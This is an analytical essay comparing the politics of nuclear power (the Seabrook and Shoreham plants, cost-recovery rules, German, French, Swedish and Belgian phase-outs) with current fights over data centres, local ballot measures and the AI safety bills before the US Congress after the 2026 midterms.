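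The US Supreme Court gave states a lot of freedom to decide who pays for abandoned nuclear plants. In January 1989 it upheld, by eight votes to one, a Pennsylvania law that stopped utilities from charging customers for plants they had abandoned. The Court let Pennsylvania put the loss on shareholders but did not require other states to do the same, so an industry newsletter overstated the decision when it headed its report *USA; Supreme Court bars recovery of costs from abandoned nuclear power plants*.

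The newsletter predicted that shareholders would now be warier of any risky project. *Prudence issues affecting the US Electric Utility Industry*, a late-1980s report by United Engineers and Constructors that the Department of Energy funded, said disallowances had already had this effect and listed them among the reasons no utility had ordered a reactor since 1978. The company worked in the power plant business and had an interest in blaming regulators, but its claim is plausible for the 1980s. Disallowances on that scale gave utilities a good reason not to start ordering again, although they came too late to explain why orders collapsed in 1974 and 1975.

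According to the same report, they also discouraged coal plants, which suggests that fear of radiation was not essential. A commission facing angry customers and a bill for several billion dollars had enough reason to be strict. Where people also feared a plant, opponents of nuclear power could join forces with customers who cared only about their bills, as happened in New Hampshire.

### Seabrook

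Public Service Company of New Hampshire, the state's largest electric utility, announced plans in December 1968 for a reactor on the coast at Seabrook. It expected to finish in 1974 and, according to a local history from the Lane Memorial Library, did not foresee trouble getting permits. Residents founded the Seacoast Anti-Pollution League within months. The plan grew to two reactors, and in 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 protesters who had occupied the site.

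Electricity bills caused the company more trouble than the protesters, who did not stop construction. State regulators had let it put $111 million of unfinished work at Seabrook into its rate base, according to LexPlug's summary of *Legislative Utility Consumers' Council v. Public Service Co*, a 1979 court case over the charge. Governor Meldrim Thomson, a firm supporter of the plant, defended charging customers before it was finished. Hugh Gallen campaigned against the charge and beat him in the 1978 election. Valley News attributes Thomson's defeat to the charge and to voters having grown tired of him.

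The New Hampshire General Court's *Public Utility Rate Base; Exclusions* (1979) keeps the cost of building, owning or financing an unfinished project out of customers' bills until the project is serving them. The law is one paragraph long and does not mention nuclear power or safety. It took effect on 7 May 1979, less than six weeks after Three Mile Island, but the issue had decided an election before the accident.

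The law, which opponents of Seabrook had welcomed, inadvertently gave the plant's owner a strong reason to finish it. The company could start charging for the plant once it was complete, but the law barred it from ever recovering its money if it gave up, so the longer it kept building, the more it stood to lose by stopping.

State regulators reasoned in a similar way when the company ran short of cash. In 38 days of hearings in the winter of 1984–85, they considered whether to let it borrow up to $525 million more. The owners had by then given up on the second reactor. The regulators expected the first to cost $4.6 billion to $4.7 billion in all, but only about $1 billion of that remained to be spent. The New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Appeal of Conservation Law Foundation of New England, Inc* (1986) explains that they compared the cost of other sources of power with the remaining $1 billion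 alone, because somebody would have to bear the cost already incurred whether or not the plant opened. On that basis finishing looked worthwhile, even if starting had been a mistake.

The company owned about 36% of the project, so its share of a $4.7 billion plant would have been worth roughly $1.7 billion. A 10% return on that share would have brought in about $170 million a year, but under the 1979 law the company could collect none of this until the reactor ran. The regulators had planned for an opening in December 1986, but by then the plant had trouble getting licensed because part of Massachusetts lay within ten miles of it and Governor Michael Dukakis would not take part in planning an evacuation.

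Public Service Company of New Hampshire asked for an emergency rate increase, but on 26 January 1988 the state's highest court ruled that the ban still applied (*Petition of Public Service Company of New Hampshire*, Batchelder 1988). The company filed for bankruptcy two days later. *Appeal of Richards* (New Hampshire Supreme Court 1991) lists the three reasons the company gave: the size of its investment in Seabrook, the delay in getting a federal licence, and the law that kept it from earning anything in the meantime.

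A bankrupt company has an incentive to blame a law and a regulator. Bupp (1985), in *Seabrook*, called the project a case study in mismanagement three years before the bankruptcy. Testimony at the 1985 hearings gives this some support. William Derrickson, the project's manager, who had come from the quickly built St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida, said workers had at one stage been redoing as much as 60% of some work. Under the new arrangements, he said, the figure had in some cases fallen to 10%. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Public utilities desperate to recoup money invested in nuclear power*, Amory Lovins, a critic of nuclear power, said the industry's basic problem was economics, not politics. At Seabrook the two are hard to separate. Bad management made the plant expensive, the ban put the whole cost on the company until the plant opened, and the dispute over evacuation kept it from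 opening.

Bankruptcy did not stop the Seabrook reactor. A larger company, Northeast Utilities, agreed to buy the bankrupt one for $2.3 billion, and the reactor started up in June 1990. RE Magazine's *A Nightmare Named Seabrook* puts the total cost at $6.6 billion. Two small electric cooperatives that owned shares in the plant also went bankrupt. The reactor is still running, and its present owner calls it a low-cost producer of electricity.

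The ban did not protect customers from higher rates in the end, either. As part of the rescue, the state agreed to let rates rise by 5.5% a year for seven years, or about 45% in total. The New Hampshire Supreme Court dismissed appeals from a group of customers, who thought the increases were too large, and from three shareholders, who thought they were too small. State regulators believed the normal formula would probably have produced even higher prices, since shareholders and the new owner had absorbed part of the loss.

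Opponents of Seabrook also raised a safety concern about the company's finances. The NRC did not examine whether a regulated utility could afford to run a reactor safely, because it assumed that state commissions would always allow the utility enough money. Before the bankruptcy, opponents argued to an NRC board that this assumption was plainly false in New Hampshire. Their concern was reasonable, because a price rule that leaves a reactor's owner short of cash may make the reactor less safe if it runs anyway.

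### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced a reactor in Suffolk County, New York, in 1965. A reader's letter in Newsday recalls that the company soon chose a site at Shoreham and planned to open the plant in 1973 at a cost of $65 million to $75 million. LILCO then enlarged the plant and planned others nearby that it never built. The backup diesel generators proved faulty. By the mid-1980s Shoreham was practically finished and had cost nearly $5 billion, around seventy times the first estimate, though inflation accounts for some of the increase.

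The plant still needed a licence to operate, and the requirements had changed. Before Three Mile Island, federal regulators paid little attention to the effects of an accident outside a plant, because they assumed that safety systems would make an evacuation unnecessary. In June 1980 Congress told the NRC to require an adequate emergency plan for every new operating licence. That August the agency published a rule with sixteen standards for these plans. In most of them, it assumed that the utility, the state and the local government would work together.

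At most plants this worked as a safety rule, and states and counties drew up plans and practised them. The rule also gave local officials influence over reactors that they had never had before, because a plan was much harder to approve without them.

Congress had foreseen that some governments might not cooperate. It preferred a state or local plan that met federal standards, but it also allowed the NRC to license a plant based on a utility's plan if that would protect the public. The agency included only a short, vague provision for such cases. It later said this perhaps reflected optimism that states and localities would always want to take part.

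Suffolk County at first worked with LILCO on a plan and then withdrew. In September 1982 a LILCO vice-president wrote to urge the county to resume, and the company later quoted his letter in a filing to the NRC. Early in 1983 the county legislature voted 15 to 1 that the county could not evacuate people safely. The county executive, Peter Cohalan, announced that Shoreham "should never operate". New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, sided with the county.

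The state and county objected because Long Island is narrow, its roads are crowded, and people living east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to reach the mainland. IEEE Spectrum's *Evacuation planning for Lilco's Shoreham plant* reported that they refused to join any emergency plan because they believed none could work. This made their position hard to test, since a better plan might have resolved specific complaints but could not satisfy governments that refused to take part.

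The refusal could also have made residents less safe if the reactor had opened without the county's help. Officials were betting that the refusal would keep the plant shut.

LILCO proposed to manage an evacuation with its own employees. When it prepared to rehearse the plan in 1986, the county also refused to take part in the rehearsal, as Roberts explained to the White House's chief lawyer in *Shoreham Nuclear Plant* (1986). The same year, the NRC ruled that it had to consider a utility's plan on its merits. In March 1987 the agency proposed a general rule for judging such plans, and the public sent about 11,500 individual letters and 27,000 form letters. The Los Angeles Times article *NRC Acts to Bypass Local Veto of A-Plants* reports that Cuomo and Dukakis appeared before the agency to object. The House of Representatives rejected an amendment that would have blocked the rule for Shoreham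 and Seabrook, the only two plants the rule then affected.

The NRC adopted the rule in late 1987 on the assumption that officials who refused to plan for an accident would still do their best to protect people if one happened. This is a reasonable guess about how a police chief would behave, but help is less effective when it hasn't been rehearsed.

That rule ended the county's power to block the licence, but LILCO had no time or allies left. Its finances were weak, and a storm in 1985 had left parts of eastern Long Island without electricity for up to two weeks. In February 1989 the company agreed to hand Shoreham to the state for one dollar. The NRC granted a full-power licence about six weeks later. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74* calls the result the most expensive electricity never generated. The American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham* records that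 the reactor ran at 5% of full power during tests before the state had it dismantled.

Richard Kessel, a state consumer official during the dispute, told Long Island Press that Shoreham would have operated commercially if the state had not made its deal. The plant's licence supports that view. The county's refusal helped keep the reactor closed by delaying it for about six years, while interest accumulated and LILCO grew weaker, until the company preferred a settlement with the state to opening the plant.

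Seabrook went through the same dispute over evacuation and opened. The difference probably lies in what the objecting government could offer or withhold.

| | Seabrook | Shoreham |
|---|---|---|
| Who refused to plan | Massachusetts | Suffolk County and New York State |
| Did that state control the main owner's prices? | No | Yes |
| Full-power licence | March 1990 | April 1989 |
| What happened to the plant | Still running | Dismantled |

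Massachusetts could delay a plant across its border, but it had no authority over the New Hampshire company's income. New York could and did promise LILCO higher electricity prices in exchange for closing the reactor. Long Islanders, most of whom had wanted the plant shut, then paid for much of the plant through their electricity bills.

### Who pays for a data centre's electricity?

No state commission sets the price of a chatbot, so AI companies charge what customers will pay. If they waste a billion dollars training a model, their investors lose it without any prudence review. The rate bases and disallowances in nuclear power's history therefore have no direct counterpart in AI development.

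But AI runs on computers in data centres, which buy electricity from companies whose prices states do control. Even in states where power stations compete with one another, a regulated monopoly usually owns the local wires. A large data centre can use as much power as a city, and the utility may need new lines, substations and power stations to supply it.

The formula for reactors shows why households worry about this. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on equipment for one data centre, with the same 10% return and 40-year depreciation as before. The first-year cost is $125 million. If the data centre pays it all, other customers lose nothing, and they may gain if it also helps to pay for the existing grid. If the data centre closes after five years, $875 million is still in the rate base, and the commission must decide who else will pay it. Heatmap's *A Backup Plan for the AI Boom* warns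 that billions of dollars of energy assets would be at risk if the boom proved to be a bubble.

Some states have responded with special tariffs for very large users. In July 2025 Ohio's commission approved one for AEP Ohio, a utility that serves the Columbus area. For up to twelve years, a new data centre must pay for at least 85% of the power it reserves, even if it uses less. Before the tariff, developers had asked AEP Ohio for about 30 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of thirty large reactors. Afterwards the requests fell to about 13 gigawatts.

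Much of the lost demand probably never existed, so the drop is weak evidence that a price rule has stopped more construction than any AI safety law. Goldman Sachs explains that developers often apply in several regions at once and build only at the best site. A company that makes four applications for one data centre has little reason to keep the three it won't use once each comes with a twelve-year bill.

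The tariff doesn't remove the risk to households either. In the example above, twelve years of depreciation would repay only $300 million of the $1 billion, and later customers would have to pay the remaining $700 million unless the data centre stayed. The tariff also doesn't protect households if demand from data centres raises the market price of electricity for everyone.

Higher electricity prices are also unlikely to stop a rich company from building. A data centre that used one gigawatt continuously would consume 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. At $80 per megawatt-hour, that would cost about $700 million. If a commission raised the price by a quarter, the owner would pay another $175 million a year, on a project whose buildings and chips cost tens of billions. New Hampshire's law could ruin a small utility because the utility had no other large source of money, but Microsoft and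 Google have plenty of other income.

Utilities earn a return on what they build to serve data centres, so they have their own reason to want them. A commission that wants to protect households therefore has to watch the utility as well as the AI company.

### Towns vote on data centres

Opponents of data centres have done better with local governments, which control land use. They have also won votes at state level. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on large data centres in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

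Residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted by 2,710 to 1,371 to limit how the city could subsidise big projects. The city can set up a special district, pay for roads and pipes there, and recover the money from the extra property tax that the development brings in. It must now ask voters before creating any such district worth $10 million or more. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* lists the vote, although its summary of the measure does not refer to data centres. Like California's law on nuclear waste, the measure affects a disliked project through its finances.

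Voters in Monterey Park, California, approved Measure NDC, a proposal from the city government to prohibit data centres through the city's land-use plan.

Many more places voted on 3 November 2026, the day of the congressional elections. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 local measures on data centres, and voters favoured limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require an extra review for certain developments. Voters had also favoured limits in all six earlier contests that year.

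The 40 results differ a great deal in their legal effect:

| Result on 3 November | Number |
|---|---|
| Complete ban on data centres | 5 |
| Partial ban, such as a ban on large ones | 12 |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 |
| New zoning rules | 2 |
| Requirement for voters' approval | 2 |
| Financial guarantee from developers | 1 |
| Voters refused to rezone land or approve a site | 5 |
| Voters refused to uphold terms for talks with a developer | 1 |
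| Non-binding vote against data centres, or refusal to endorse them | 9 |

Nine of the 40 measures are therefore non-binding. Eleven of the 17 bans are in Ohio, so the movement is more concentrated than the headline number suggests. Measures also usually reach the ballot where somebody has already organised against a project, so the places that voted were not a random sample. Even so, voters rejected all seven non-binding measures that supported data centres. The results also fit Gallup's polling, which found strong opposition to local data centres.

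Opponents of data centres can't always get a public vote. In Independence, Missouri, they tried to force a referendum on tax incentives for a data centre, but a judge ruled in March 2026 that the city's decision was not open to one. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. Both disputes went to court, according to Ballotpedia, much as disputes over reactor permits had.

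### Do the projects stop, or move?

The clearest case of a vote blocking a particular project is in Wilmington, Ohio. A developer wanted to build a $6 billion data centre there, and the city rezoned four pieces of land for it. Residents collected enough signatures to put the decision to a vote, and in November voters rejected all four rezonings.

Companies had dropped other data center plans before anyone voted. In September 2025, Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis just before the city council was due to vote. The next month, Microsoft abandoned a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another nearby. In August 2025, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large project, but the developer kept planning to build there under the county's authority.

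These were defeats for the companies, but they don't show that the country ended up with less computing power. A utility in New Hampshire had to supply customers in that state, and it had spent billions of dollars on one coastal site by the time its opponents were strongest. A developer of data centres, by contrast, can train a model in one state and sell it in all fifty. Most local refusals also come before construction, when a company loses little by leaving. LILCO, for example, would have lost far less if Suffolk County had refused to cooperate in 1970.

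Ordinary problems still delay more data centres than voters do. According to Goldman Sachs, only about 72% of data centres due to open within a year have historically opened on time, most often because of shortages of equipment or workers. Once a developer has its permits, construction typically takes 18 to 24 months, so a six-month moratorium could lengthen a project by a quarter to a third if the company waited. Because chips quickly go out of date, a delay that long is serious and gives the company a good reason not to wait.

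Refusals could have a larger effect if they became common in the places best suited to data centres. Land with a strong grid connection and cheap power is limited. If many places that have it refused at once, companies would have to pay more, wait longer or build abroad, but seventeen local bans are far too few to cause this.

The voters' reasons matter too, because they determine what would satisfy them. A measure that passed in Grove City, Ohio, requires a public vote on any development that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts of power or use over half a million gallons of water daily. Those thresholds concern a development's effects on its neighbours, as do complaints about noise. A company could meet many of these objections by paying for its own power, recycling its water and building farther from houses. These changes would not make the AI models in its data centres any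 less dangerous, and none of the measures Bonatesta describes requires a developer to test a model, report an accident or keep a system under human control.

Fear of AI may still be one reason people turn out to vote, just as fear of radiation lay behind arguments about the cost of nuclear waste. The ballot results don't show whether it is, because voters who fear extinction cast the same vote as those who dislike the noise.

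A construction ban could affect safety if lifting it depended on what AI companies did about their models. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a national moratorium on AI data centres that would end only on certain conditions. *Resolved*, a briefing for debaters, compares it with state moratoria on reactors, most of which are also conditional. California's has lasted fifty years because the federal government has never met its condition on nuclear waste, and reactor companies could not meet it themselves. A condition that nobody could meet would make the AI moratorium a permanent ban, but one that AI companies could meet, such as passing an independent safety test, would give them a reason to make their models safer.

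## When do political parties turn fear into law?

A town can ban data centres by a direct vote, but a national moratorium like the one Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed has to pass a legislature, where parties decide which proposals come to a vote. Laws to close reactors in Europe also depended on parties. France and Germany both had large anti-nuclear protests in the 1970s, yet only Germany passed a law to close all its reactors. The main difference was that German opponents of nuclear power had their own party, and a larger party wanted its votes.

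### Why French parties avoided the issue

French policy stayed pro-nuclear whether public opinion moved for or against reactors. Brouard and Guinaudeau argue that this was because the large parties had allies or internal divisions that made the issue politically risky to raise.

In the late 1970s, France's Socialists were in opposition while the government built reactors rapidly. Many party members disliked the programme, but the Socialists needed the Communists to win, and the Communists supported nuclear power. So did the CGT, a communist-led union that was strong in the state electricity company. In the 1981 presidential election, the Socialist candidate, François Mitterrand, promised to start no more reactors until the country had voted on them in a referendum. After he won, he cancelled a plant at Plogoff in Brittany, where residents had fought the police over it. But he never held the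 referendum, and that autumn the National Assembly approved more reactors.

On the right, the Gaullists had launched the programme and had nothing to gain by drawing attention to its critics. A voter who feared reactors therefore had no large party to turn to. Small parties had little chance of winning seats, because France normally elects its parliament in single-member districts, where a party with 5% of the vote everywhere usually wins none.

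The French Greens won concessions when the Socialists wanted their help. The two parties made a pact for the 1997 election, and the new government closed Superphénix, an expensive experimental reactor with a long record of breakdowns. A second pact, in 2011, led to a 2015 law that was supposed to cut nuclear power's share of electricity from about 75% to 50% by 2025. By then the Greens had little leverage over the Socialists, who had won a majority with their close allies in 2012. Parliament later postponed the target to 2035, then dropped it in 2023. The only power reactors that closed after the 2015 law were the two at Fessenheim, the oldest in the country.

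### How the German Greens got a phase-out

Germany elects the Bundestag, its lower house, by proportional representation, so a party that wins at least 5% of the national vote gets roughly the same share of the seats. The Greens, who grew partly out of local campaigns against reactors, entered the Bundestag in 1983. After Chernobyl, the much larger Social Democratic Party (SPD) also turned against nuclear power and promised to end it within ten years, but the party remained in opposition until 1998.

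In that year's election the SPD won 298 of 669 seats, 37 short of a majority. The Greens won 6.7% of the vote and 47 seats. Unemployment had dominated the campaign, yet the two parties' coalition agreement committed them to ending nuclear power by law, and a Green, Jürgen Trittin, became environment minister. The law then depended on who was in government:

- June 2000: the government and the utilities agreed on a phase-out, which would close each reactor after about 32 years of operation.
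- April 2002: the phase-out law took effect. It also banned new reactors.
- 2005 to 2009: the SPD governed with the Christian Democrats, who wanted to run the reactors for longer. The SPD refused, so the law stayed.
- Autumn 2010: the Christian Democrats, now in coalition with the pro-business Free Democrats, extended reactor lives by an average of 12 years.
- Summer 2011: the same coalition reversed itself after Fukushima and set a deadline of the end of 2022.
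- April 2023: the last three reactors closed, a few months late because Russia had cut off most of Germany's gas.

The 2000 agreement gave the Greens much less than they wanted. It limited the reactors' remaining output to 2,623 terawatt-hours in total but set no closing dates. The reactors were producing about 160 terawatt-hours a year, so at that rate the allowance would have lasted about 16 years. But companies could transfer allowances from old plants to newer ones, and total output would fall as plants closed, so the last reactors were likely to run into the early 2020s.

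The utilities accepted this partly because it protected them from a faster phase-out. They also had no plans for new reactors that the ban would disrupt, since the newest German reactor had opened in 1989. That made the phase-out much easier for the SPD to concede than it would have been for a French government in the middle of a building programme.

### Why a small party can get a law that few voters put first

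Suppose a large party has 45 of a parliament's 100 seats, and a small party has 10. Most of the large party's voters would mildly prefer to keep the country's reactors, but they care far more about jobs and taxes. The small party's voters care about reactors above all. If the large party agrees to close them, it loses few votes and gains control of the government. If the small party joins the government and gets nothing on reactors, it may lose most of its supporters, so the large party has good reason to believe it would walk out. Both parties are better off with the deal, even if most voters would have rejected closing the reactors as a separate question.

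The German Greens had already shown that they would leave a government over nuclear power when their first state coalition with the SPD, in Hesse, collapsed in 1987 in a dispute over a plutonium plant. But in 1998 the SPD could also have formed a majority with the Free Democrats or the Christian Democrats. The SPD had opposed nuclear power for twelve years, so the Greens did not have to convert it. They probably made it keep a promise that it might otherwise have neglected, as Mitterrand had neglected his.

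In Switzerland, a small party had to persuade voters instead. The Swiss Greens, who had about 7% of the vote, collected enough signatures to force a referendum in 2016 on closing reactors after 45 years. In *Behavioral and Institutionalist Perspectives on Preference Formation in a Contested Political Context* (2019), Rinscheid followed more than 1,000 voters through the campaign. Many initially supported the proposal but changed their minds when they considered that Switzerland might import electricity made from coal. The proposal lost, with 54% voting against it. The German Greens had won a law with a similar share of the vote, but without having to face a referendum.

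Germany reversed its nuclear policy in 2011 while the Greens were in opposition, so coalition bargaining doesn't explain the change. Rinscheid, comparing responses to Fukushima in Germany, Canada and Japan, attributes the German law to long-standing opposition to nuclear power combined with politicians who worked to change their colleagues' minds. In Canada and Japan, strong pro-nuclear interests faced a weak anti-nuclear coalition. The Greens still mattered in Germany as electoral rivals. Two weeks after the accident, they won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg to end 58 years of Christian Democratic rule there.

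### Sweden's compromise

Thorbjörn Fälldin became prime minister of Sweden in 1976 after promising to end nuclear power, more than twenty years before Germany had a phase-out. His Centre Party, originally a farmers' party, was in a stronger position than the German Greens in most respects. But both of its coalition partners supported reactors, and the government fell apart over the issue in 1978.

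After Three Mile Island the parties decided to hold a referendum, which kept reactors from dominating the 1979 election. Voters in March 1980 had three options, and all of them ended in a phase-out:

| Option | Main supporters | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Finish and use up to 12 reactors, then phase them out | Moderates (conservative) | 18.9% |
| The same, with more energy saving and public ownership | Social Democrats, Liberals | 39.1% |
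| Build no more, and close the six running reactors within ten years | Centre Party, Communists | 38.7% |

The other 3.3% of ballots were blank. So 58% of voters chose a formal phase-out of nuclear power that would first double the number of running reactors. Parliament set a 2010 deadline for the phase-out, and by 1985 all 12 reactors were running.

The Social Democrats were divided over nuclear power, and the compromise let them satisfy both supporters and opponents by putting the closures thirty years away. In 1997 they agreed with the Centre and Left parties to drop the deadline and close the two reactors at Barsebäck, across a strait from Copenhagen. In 2010 a centre-right majority voted by 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors. That majority included the Centre Party, which had dropped its opposition the year before to keep the centre-right alliance together. In 2023 parliament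 removed the limit of ten reactors.

### How long the laws last

Belgium's law came from a deal much like Germany's. The Greens joined a coalition with liberals and socialists in 1999, and parliament passed a phase-out in January 2003. The Greens lost badly in the election that May, and the Flemish Green party lost all its seats in the lower house, but the law stayed in force. Later governments let some reactors run longer. The government that did so in 2022 had a Green energy minister. Parliament did not repeal the law until May 2025, by 102 votes to 8 with 31 abstentions.

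A phase-out law can long outlast the coalition that passed it, because repealing it takes a majority that cares enough to act. Until then, companies have little reason to plan new reactors, even when most politicians have lost interest in the law. Swiss voters approved a ban on new reactors in 2017, and the government proposed lifting it in 2024. Italy, which closed its last reactors in 1990, is only now rebuilding the legal basis for new ones.

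Repealing a phase-out also restores much less nuclear capacity than the phase-out removed. By the end of 2025 Belgium had shut five of its seven reactors, and an act of parliament could not reopen them. In Germany, the Christian Democrats criticised the final closures, but when they returned to power in 2025, their coalition agreement with the SPD contained no plan to restart the plants.

### President Trump and the election of 2026

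The United States has no party like the Greens, and its president can veto bills passed by Congress. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed new warnings about AI as the work of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). The warnings included calls from the heads of the leading AI companies for a slower pace. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, answered that companies that wanted to slow down could do so themselves. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, agreed and suggested a summit with the companies.

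Basu thought federal regulation was almost unimaginable, probably until early 2029, whoever won Congress. Democrats then won both houses in November. They now control investigations, can block the president's nominees, and have a strong position in negotiations over spending (Franzen, 2026, *What the Democratic 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

AI was probably not the reason they won. Brent Buchanan, whose Republican polling firm Cygnal surveyed voters after the election, said AI came last among the reasons for their vote, at 1%. The same voters put AI companies and data centres among the industries that Democrats should crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

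Other evidence suggests the opposite. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) takes a similar exit-poll result as proof that the issue mattered. The polls can both be right, because a voter can call several issues major factors but has only one main reason. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for local reasons. The 1% is the better measure of what decided the election.

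Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known by then to have lost had records favourable to the AI industry. Without the same figure for Republicans who kept their seats, this is weak evidence that those records contributed to the losses. Opposing the industry didn't guarantee a win either. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, lost after saying in September that "we must slow down development".

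Newsweek compared every member of Congress on a scale from 1, most sceptical of AI, to 5, most enthusiastic. The party averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and far apart only on data centres, where Republicans scored 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. So data centres have become politicised, meaning that the parties take opposing sides and compete for votes over them, but AI safety mostly has not. That makes it easier for the parties to agree on safety, but it also removes a motive to do so, because neither can win many votes by being the party that cares about it.

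### The bills before Congress

By early December, members of Congress had published several proposals for controlling frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government stop dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further.

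| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Outside evaluators work inside the largest companies; the government can order fixes or pause a model |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Advanced models need approval before release; outside organisations test them |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators test models inside companies; models must meet federal safety standards |
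| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced development, with up to 20 years in prison for violations |

The first three are safety rules, though the regulator could also use the SAFE AI Act to slow development deliberately. The Act would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues point out that the oversight requirement could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of the Act's provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, companies would have until September 2028 to comply with them.

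Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act shows how quickly expectations for AI regulation have changed. She introduced the original bill in the summer with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, when Republicans controlled Congress. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Trahan writes that its safety and transparency requirements once seemed the most that supporters could hope for. Her revised version adds the power to pause models and a duty to report near misses as well as serious incidents. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

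None of these bills is likely to pass before the new Congress meets in January. Any that have not passed by then will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

A new bill would then need votes that the Democrats don't have. Senate rules let 41 senators block most legislation, so a bill usually needs 60 votes. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. On those provisional figures, they would need four Republican senators to pass a bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if everyone votes.

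Hashim expects a strong law in the first months of 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it, because Trump hates losing and the companies are softening their opposition. The administration's actions since September are better evidence that Trump could change his position than a guess about his mood. In October the White House set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval system as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. A president who objects to regulation by Congress may object less to control by the White House. But he or a later president can drop a White House policy without anyone's approval, whereas Belgium's law survived even after the Greens lost every Flemish seat.

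### What could replace a coalition deal

In the weeks after a German election, a party can refuse to help form a government until it gets what it wants. American parties lack this leverage because voters choose the president separately, and he stays in office even if Congress rejects everything he proposes. Americans who put AI safety first have to find their bargaining power elsewhere.

Parties may be able to turn fear into law when Congress has to pass a bill. Congress must approve spending every year or parts of the government close, and it has passed a defence bill annually for more than six decades. The president can sign or veto such a bill only as a whole, so members try to attach other measures to it. In 1980, Congress put a requirement for nuclear evacuation plans into a bill authorising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget. Supporters of AI companies tried the same tactic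 in 2025 to ban state AI laws, but failed. Both supporters and opponents of regulation can use must-pass bills, though Congress can still remove the attached measures.

Committee chairs decide which bills get hearings and usually which get a vote, so one determined chair can matter more than dozens of sympathetic members. Hashim and Irwin (*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026) expected Senator Maria Cantwell to run the Senate Commerce Committee if Democrats won. Cantwell has called for "constant oversight" of frontier models by government and independent experts. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January, supports a "kill switch" for models that get out of control.

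Control of committees can also lead to quarrels within a party. Democratic leaders were annoyed that Trahan had proposed the FRONTIER Act with a Republican without going through them, and many Democrats rejected its first version because it would have overridden state laws. Coalition partners settle such disputes in a written agreement before they take office, but Democrats will have to settle theirs while they legislate. They have at least three rival bills and don't agree on whether to pause AI development.

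The closest equivalent to the Greens in AI politics is a faction that crosses party lines. Gage identifies six factions and finds that left-wing and pro-Trump populists both oppose data centres. There is less overlap on safety, but some Republicans have broken with the president. Senator Josh Hawley is investigating AI's "existential risk", and Celeste Maloy has backed the SAFE AI Act. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a narrower plan that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them.

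The size of the Democratic victory weakens any such group inside the party. With 261 seats, Democratic leaders could lose 43 of their own members on a House vote and still win, a margin the SPD did not have in 1998. They could therefore easily ignore a dozen representatives who threatened to vote against everything until Congress regulated AI.

A Senate bill would need Republican votes, and the Republicans who provide them may ask for weaker rules. They could also demand pre-emption of state laws in return. A Senate draft from September would have let Washington block unsafe models while overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The policy analyst Adam Thierer said in October that there would be no compromise without pre-emption. These Republicans will probably want less regulation than the bill's other supporters, whereas the German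 Greens, who also held the deciding votes, wanted more than their partner.

A Democratic Senate can still bargain with the president by holding up his nominees and refusing spending he wants, then relenting if he signs an AI bill. This would work for much the same reason as a coalition deal, provided that Democrats cared more about AI than about the other things they could demand. Because voters rank AI so low among their concerns, Democrats may prefer to use that leverage on health care or prices.

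### Does any European party put AI first?

Proportional representation helps small parties win seats, which gives European opponents of AI an opportunity that Americans lack. Several parties want stricter rules, but none with a substantial number of seats appears to treat AI as the Greens treated reactors. Greens in the European Parliament pushed for bans on facial recognition in public places during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and Pirate parties, which campaign on digital rights, took a similar position. Both worried mainly about surveillance and discrimination, and neither brought down a national government over frontier models.

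In 2023 the German Greens were part of a coalition government that wanted weaker rules for AI. Germany argued for self-regulation of general-purpose models while Robert Habeck, one of the Greens' leaders, was economics minister. The party didn't make the issue a condition of staying in the coalition. AI was a secondary concern for most Green voters, so the party had no reason to give up something its members cared about more.

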